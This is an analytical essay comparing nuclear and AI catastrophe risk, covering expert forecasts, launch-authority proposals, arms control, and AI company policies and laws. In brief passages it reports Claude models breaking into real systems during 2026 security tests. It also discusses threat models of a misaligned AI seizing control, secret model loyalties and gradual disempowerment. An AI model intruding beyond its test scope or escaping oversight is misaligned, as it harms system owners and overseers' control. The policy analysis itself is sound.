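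The intrusions of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real systems, are the closest AI equivalent to a near miss. They show that safeguards can fail, but not how close they came to a catastrophe, because nobody knows what a comparable failure by a more capable model would do. In the nuclear false alarm of 1979, by contrast, the missiles' destructive power was well known.

### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

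With so little data, researchers have asked people to estimate the risks. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Williams and colleagues then ran a larger nuclear study between March and August 2024, in which the median participant spent nine hours on two surveys.

The table gives median answers. The 2022 questions used a much higher threshold than the 2024 one, since 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people.

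| Outcome | Who answered | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 110 specialists, 41 superforecasters (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12 specialists, 88 superforecasters (2022) | 8% | 4% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 30 specialists, 88 superforecasters (2022) | 12% | 2.1% |
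| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 29 specialists, 88 superforecasters (2022) | 3% | 0.38% |

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the 2024 study, the middle half of the nuclear specialists' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%. The median estimate in a separate sample of 401 members of the American public was 10%.

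Ten million deaths is also a much lower threshold than total nuclear war. A war between India and Pakistan could kill that many people, and the specialists spread the risk fairly evenly across five regional rivalries. The median specialist attributed only about a fifth to a quarter of the risk to Russia and NATO. This group would therefore presumably put the probability of an exchange in which Russia and the United States fired most of their arsenals well below 5%.

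None of these questions isolates a leader who starts a war unprovoked. The closest is about a "deliberate" detonation, meaning that a country attacks on the basis of accurate information. The median specialist put the chance of one before 2030 at 1%, and would then raise the forecast of catastrophe by 2045 from 5% to 20%. Multiplying 1% by 20% gives 0.2%. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 0.03%. These estimates are crude because the medians for different questions may come from different people, and because they leave out first detonations from 2030 onward. But "deliberate" also includes a leader who uses a nuclear weapon while losing a war, so unprovoked attacks must account for only part of each estimate.

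The participants worried mostly about conflict. The median specialist thought fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would more than double the risk. An accidental detonation wouldn't change the median forecast, and about 15% of participants would lower theirs, because the shock might frighten governments into being more careful.

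The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which summarises a later article on the survey, reports that participants thought ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons was relatively unimportant for reducing the risk. Presumably they saw a president acting alone as a small part of the danger. They may also have doubted that requiring a second person's approval would stop a determined president.

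### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

In 2022 the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Each group of specialists was more worried about its own subject than the superforecasters were. This may be because the specialists knew more, or because people who fear a danger are more likely to work on it.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a May and June 2026 survey of a panel that began with 339 AI experts. The panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow until 2030, and AI is still only a capable assistant, the median estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical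 work, the median estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%. Whether AI looks more dangerous than nuclear weapons on this measure therefore depends largely on how fast someone expects AI to improve.

Forecasters thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The 50-death threshold, which California's law also uses, is too low for these figures to be estimates of a global catastrophe.

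Another high figure may have a similar explanation. A chart based on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a late-2025 study of 272 experts, puts the chance of dangerous AI capabilities causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5%. The panel's highest figure for 2030 is 1%. The two large groups of experts were more likely picturing different events than disagreeing that much about the same one.

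*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is still the largest survey with published figures on the risk of extinction from AI. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and was carried out in October 2023. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. For one question, 1,321 people estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date specified. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. The question also includes futures in which everyone survives but has no power, so the 5% is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

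*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey which suggests that researchers have become more anxious, with more than half in favour of slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Support for that policy doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who puts the risk at 2% could support it as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

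In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. This hundredfold gap is compatible with the much smaller gap in the 2022 tournament because the two sets of estimates cover different outcomes. Most of Ord's gap comes from what happens after the catastrophe. He thinks people would probably survive and recover from even a terrible nuclear war, whereas an AI that took control might never give it back.

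### The numbers from September 2026

The best-known recent figure comes from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation, he wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

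Others gave much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no date, and OpenAI's Marcus Williams at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A headline could easily omit that condition or the date. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly but changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later.

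Shendruk mainly objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific when no data support it. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, would mostly agree. He gave a range of 10% to 20% in August but said in the same interview that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun also calls any figure a wild guess, but thinks AI doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These people know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, so their alarm deserves some weight, but their exact percentages deserve much less. Hubinger's 10% chance that everyone will die by 2036 is about 500 times the median that AI specialists gave in 2022 for extinction by 2030. The later date and better models can't easily explain a difference that large. The people in the news were also the ones with something striking to say. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public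 Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before hearing the speakers. The most likely reason is that worried people chose to attend.

### How far to trust any of this

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Forecasters badly and consistently underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

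Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no relation to people's views on long-term risk. Accuracy on questions such as benchmark scores or the price of hydrogen therefore doesn't show whether the worried specialists were right about catastrophe. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the group's median improved accuracy, which is a decent reason to prefer a panel's forecast to any one person's, even a famous person's.

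In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI worked on the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other's estimate.

The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of risk. In a 2023 survey, people asked for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100 gave a median of 5%. Asked for the same chance as "1 in X", they gave about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to a related worry about the survey of AI researchers by noting that four different questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. That consistency is somewhat reassuring, but people who have no clear idea of a small risk may just pick a small round number, and 5% is a common choice.

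A deeper problem is that nuclear forecasters get little feedback, whereas weather forecasters improve because they can check their predictions every day. Williams and colleagues admit that most evidence of forecasting skill concerns events one to six months ahead. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None came, but an event with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five, so the outcome doesn't show whether they were wrong. If the world reaches 2045 without a nuclear catastrophe, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 1% over the specialists' 5% by a factor of only 1.04.

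To get round this, the researchers score people partly on how well they predict each other's forecasts. That rewards careful thought, but it can't reveal an error that everyone shares, and the tournament's forecasters shared one about how fast AI would advance.

Forecasts are more useful when they depend on something observable, and the AI panel's forecast depends on the pace of progress. Its experts think a catastrophe this century is about five times as likely with rapid progress (10%) as with slow progress (2%). So far, progress has tended to be faster than the panel expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on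 8 May, before the survey had closed. The 10% estimate therefore deserves more weight than the 2%.

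## Which safeguards bear on each danger

Most safeguards stop only one kind of failure. A treaty that limits warheads won't stop a president from firing the ones that remain, and a company's tests of a new model won't stop a terrorist from using an old one he has already downloaded. Knowing which step each safeguard blocks is therefore more useful than counting the safeguards on each danger.

### Nuclear limits after New START

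New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases, though inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Woolf (2026) points out in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that no legally binding limits on the two countries' nuclear forces remain.

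President Putin had offered to keep to the main limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) reports that President Trump didn't respond. His administration wanted talks that included China. China has refused to join since 2019 and has proposed that nuclear states agree not to use nuclear weapons first.

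On 19 November the three leaders met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war can't be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms talks, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient". Their countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022, and the five have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. American officials say they have also held quieter mid-level talks on China's forces and nuclear testing.

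Even a working New START would have left enough weapons for a total nuclear war. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, at least five times the 150 to 300 that each side aimed at the other's cities in the Princeton simulation. Arms control helps earlier in the pathway, because limits and inspections make it harder to destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike and give each side less reason to fear one.

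In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline so that their leaders could quickly clear up an accident or a misunderstanding. A call might stop a leader from retaliating for an attack that isn't happening, but it won't stop a leader who wants a war, and that leader could use the line to lie.

### Two proposals to restrict a first strike

The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (H.R. 669 in the House, S. 192 in the Senate) would give Congress the decision to start a nuclear war. The government couldn't spend money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed to the president a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies.

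Under that definition, missiles still in the air might not count as a strike that has happened, so the bill could also rule out launch on warning. But once the two officials had confirmed a single nuclear strike on an ally, the bill would not limit the size of the president's response or require it to target the country that attacked.

The bill also works only by banning spending, so a president who ignored it would still have working launch codes. But the launch order would be plainly illegal, which would remove much of the doubt about what Generals Kehler and Hyten meant when they said the military could refuse an illegal order.

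The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The House version was still in committee in July 2026, according to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup (*Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*), and both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Republicans lost control of Congress in November, so a new version might get a vote, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Senate rejected a similar proposal 68 to 10 in 1972 (Singh 2018, *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*). The public may be more receptive, since Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

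*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes leaving the decision with the president but requiring two certifications before a first strike. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do it.

Betts and Waxman worried that officers might obey a reckless order, but also that they might disobey, which would weaken civilian control of the military. Under their plan, an officer could refuse an uncertified order without breaking the law. Requiring extra people to certify an order would also make it harder for a hacker or an unhinged aide to insert a false order.

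The plan has two weaknesses. Presidents appoint both certifiers and could choose people who would agree to anything. The requirement also wouldn't apply during an enemy attack, and the proposal doesn't specify who decides whether one is under way. The first-use bill handles the second problem better, because the president can't simply declare that an attack has happened.

In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair explained that the attorney general would have to certify that a strike was proportional and not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would be enough. He thought this certificate would be a rubber stamp unless lawyers had drawn up firm guidelines in advance.

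### Speed, deterrence and the Constitution

Speed matters mainly for retaliation, and both proposals leave room for that after a nuclear attack. This weakens the argument in Whitlark's *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019) that extra approvals would cause dangerous delays. The difficult case is when an enemy seems about to fire, because Congress might still be debating when the missiles arrived. Two officials could decide in minutes if the White House could reach them, but Blair's account of missed emergency calls suggests that it sometimes couldn't.

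Deterrence is a more serious objection, at least to the first-use bill. Whitlark fears that adversaries would doubt American threats if they expected Congress to dither. Singh cites the 1991 Gulf War, when Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. Under the bill, a president couldn't make that threat credibly without an open vote first. But the administration had privately ruled out nuclear use, and analysts disagree about whether the warning worked, which weakens the example.

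Allies could also react badly. Dumbacher notes that countries under American nuclear protection want the United States to stay willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that does them extreme damage without using nuclear weapons. If they lost confidence in that willingness, some might build their own nuclear weapons. This objection is much weaker against certification, since a president with a good reason to threaten a first strike could probably get two cabinet members to agree.

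The constitutional question is unsettled. Congress has the power to declare war, while the president is commander in chief. Singh points out that the earlier Articles of Confederation let Congress direct military operations, and that the framers left this power out of the Constitution. He infers that only the president may direct operations. Supporters of the bill can answer that firing nuclear weapons at a country at peace starts a war, so it needs Congress's consent. Courts have usually declined to settle such disputes, and no court could settle one during a launch.

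Singh prefers certification partly because it doesn't involve Congress. A president could adopt it by executive order, which would avoid most of the constitutional problem. But a later president could revoke the order just as easily, and presidents who need such a limit more are less likely to accept it.

Neither proposal would bind the other eight nuclear states. For an American first strike, though, both would apply near the top of the chain of command, where one refusal can stop the strike.

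### What AI companies have promised

The leading AI companies have safety policies that name dangerous capabilities and the protections a model needs once it reaches them. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber risk comes from one of these policies. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met that threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what current models had done.

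Acting on an expectation is sensible, since a warning issued after the acceleration may come too late. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged when the company had met it, and can change the policy.

Outside evaluators can check such judgements if they get enough access. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the arrangement self-regulation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the commitment's goals, and quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White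 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Deadlines make it easier to notice a broken promise, but the accord has no legal penalty for breaking one. The companies will also choose their own auditors, who may be lenient with a client they want to keep.

### AI laws and the bills in Congress

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest penalties of the laws now in force. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. The rules mainly cover models that companies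 put on the European market, so it is unclear whether they would apply to a more dangerous model that a lab used only in its own research. They also exempt military uses.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also covers some risks from models that companies use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Both laws make problems harder to hide, but neither lets the state block a model.

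Congress has passed nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

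Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The draft that she and Republican Jay Obernolte released in June proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their July bill still aimed at uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's new version, which Obernolte isn't formally supporting, leaves stronger state laws in place. Her new version relies on independent organisations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

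Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The bill, too, relies on independent testers.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

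Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, those 18 months could bring as much progress as three years once did.

Anthropic's lobbying makes the outcome harder to predict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a leaked draft that the company was showing to lawmakers in October. He considers the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Amodei's proposals in November were tougher, but whether the company supports an actual bill will be better evidence of its position than either document.

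### Restraint without a law: the cryptography findings

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. They told the US government their findings. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency (NSA) then urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

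In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause.

This case is encouraging because companies that had found something dangerous warned the government and kept the details from attackers, apparently without a legal order. But it was also unusually easy, because keeping quiet cost them little compared with delaying a profitable model, and only two companies, both American, had to cooperate.

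The restraint may not last long. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If another developer's model finds the same weaknesses, secrecy will have helped only if people used the time to replace the vulnerable systems.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard and status | Step it blocks | Whom it binds | Who verifies it | What it leaves open |
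|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty like New START (expired) | A build-up that makes striking first tempting | The states that sign | Inspectors and satellites | An order to fire the remaining weapons |
| Crisis hotline (in use) | Retaliation for a false alarm | Nobody; leaders choose to call | Nobody | A leader who wants war |
| First-use bill (in committee) | A US first strike without Congress | The president and the military | Two defence officials confirm an enemy strike | Retaliation; other nuclear states |
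| Betts–Waxman plan (not adopted) | An uncertified US first strike | The president and the military | Defense secretary and attorney general | Compliant appointees; other nuclear states |
| Company safety policies (in use) | Use of a model without the promised protections | The company that wrote the policy | Mostly the same company | A company that changes its policy |
| White House accord (auditors due by 31 December) | Weak controls that go unnoticed | Six companies, without legal force | Auditors the companies hire | A company that breaks its promise |
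| EU AI Act (in force) | Sale of a powerful model without risk controls | Developers selling in the EU | European Commission | Many in-house and all military uses |
| California law (in force) and New York law (from January) | Concealment of risks and incidents | Large developers | State officials | Release of a dangerous model |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Use of a model the government finds dangerous | Frontier developers | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards |
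| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Release without approval | Frontier developers | Independent organisations and the regulator | Perhaps harm before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Use of an unsafe model, and runaway AI research | Frontier developers | Government evaluators | Most of the first 18 months |

### Why more checks can fail to add safety

Passing every proposal in the table might add less protection than the number of proposals suggests. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect one another in unforeseen ways and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can increase the risk because they add parts. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control room light misled operators about what was wrong by suggesting that a valve was shut when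 it had stuck open. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear command in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases is the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near the base so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or only the communications had failed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the base, or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it, and the backup could have created convincing evidence of a Soviet attack.

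AI testing has already produced a milder example. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 did so during security tests, which were a safeguard but also gave the models a chance to do harm.

Suppose that each independent check misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time and has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster itself. With one check, the chance of disaster is about 10.5%. It falls to 2.0% with two and 1.6% with three, then rises back to 2.0% with four. These numbers are invented, but if each check can itself cause harm, adding more checks eventually does more harm than good.

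Sagan later described how people may check less carefully when they know others are checking too. Suppose a lone auditor would miss a flaw 10% of the time, but three auditors who rely on one another would each miss it half the time. All three would then miss it in 12.5% of cases. Managers may also take more risks because they feel protected. A company with outside auditors, government evaluators and its own safety team could release models faster than a company with only one of these.

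The best argument against this pessimism is that nuclear weapons have had elaborate safeguards for decades and no accident has started a war. Some researchers also think organisations such as aircraft carrier crews stay safe through constant practice and overlapping checks. But Sagan found too many close calls in the nuclear records to credit good design alone.

Some new checks are compatible with his and Perrow's work. Perrow's theory supports those that give people more time to notice that something is wrong. Certification before a first strike would do that, and so would a waiting period before developers use a new model to help build the next one. Another automated warning system, by contrast, would give a president more to interpret in the same few minutes.

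### What could carry over from nuclear weapons

Some nuclear safeguards would work for AI with little change. A company could apply the two-person rule to copying a model or switching off its safeguards. It could also keep test systems fully separate from live ones, a lesson of the 1979 false alarm. Governments have begun to copy the nuclear hotline as well. The White House has announced one with China for AI incidents.

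The coded locks on nuclear weapons have only a partial equivalent for AI. A company can shut off a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded.

Of the nuclear safeguards, treaties are the hardest to apply to AI. Governments own all the warheads, and inspectors can count missiles and bombers because they are large and few. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in hours while the original stays in place. A warhead treaty can also work even if inspectors miss a few warheads, since 20 hidden ones would barely change the balance between two countries with 1,550 each. But one stolen copy of a dangerous AI model might be enough to help kill millions.

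Inspectors could instead count the chips used to train the models. The largest training runs need huge numbers of them, and only a few companies make the best ones. But in early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether its chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Better training methods also let developers do more with fewer chips, so any limit on chips would need regular tightening.

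Private ownership is less of an obstacle, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets international inspectors visit private factories. That makes it a closer model than New START. Governments would still have to pass laws binding their own companies before they could make promises to one another.

The agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons may be the easiest to extend. In September, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey urged Trump to get Xi to commit that AI would never launch a nuclear weapon by itself, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). The Arms Control Association wants all five officially recognised nuclear powers to negotiate a binding version. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said only that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good.

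### AI pathways that no safeguard addresses

No safeguard in the table addresses gradual disempowerment. All the AI measures concern dangerous models and the companies that build them, but people could lose influence through safe models that do what employers and officials ask. The SAFE AI Act would require human oversight of AI development, not of police forces, tax offices or ordinary businesses. A law against this pathway would have to protect people's role in particular decisions, and there is little agreement about which ones.

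Safeguards against a seizure of power by the people in charge are almost as weak. An auditor might find a secret loyalty in a model, but a president who openly ordered an AI force to obey only the president would control many of the officials who verify compliance. The proposed federal regulators would all be in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss. Courts and legislatures could object, as they could to any other coup, but no AI law gives them a way to inspect or disable such a force.

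Regulators can block later releases but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so there is no safeguard at the source against its misuse either. The remaining checks are outside AI policy and depend on companies screening DNA orders, hospitals spotting outbreaks and organisations fixing their software. For a takeover by a misaligned AI, some proposals do at least address the right step. The SAFE AI Act would have models tested before companies use them internally, but it isn't law and would bind only developers within reach of the United States.
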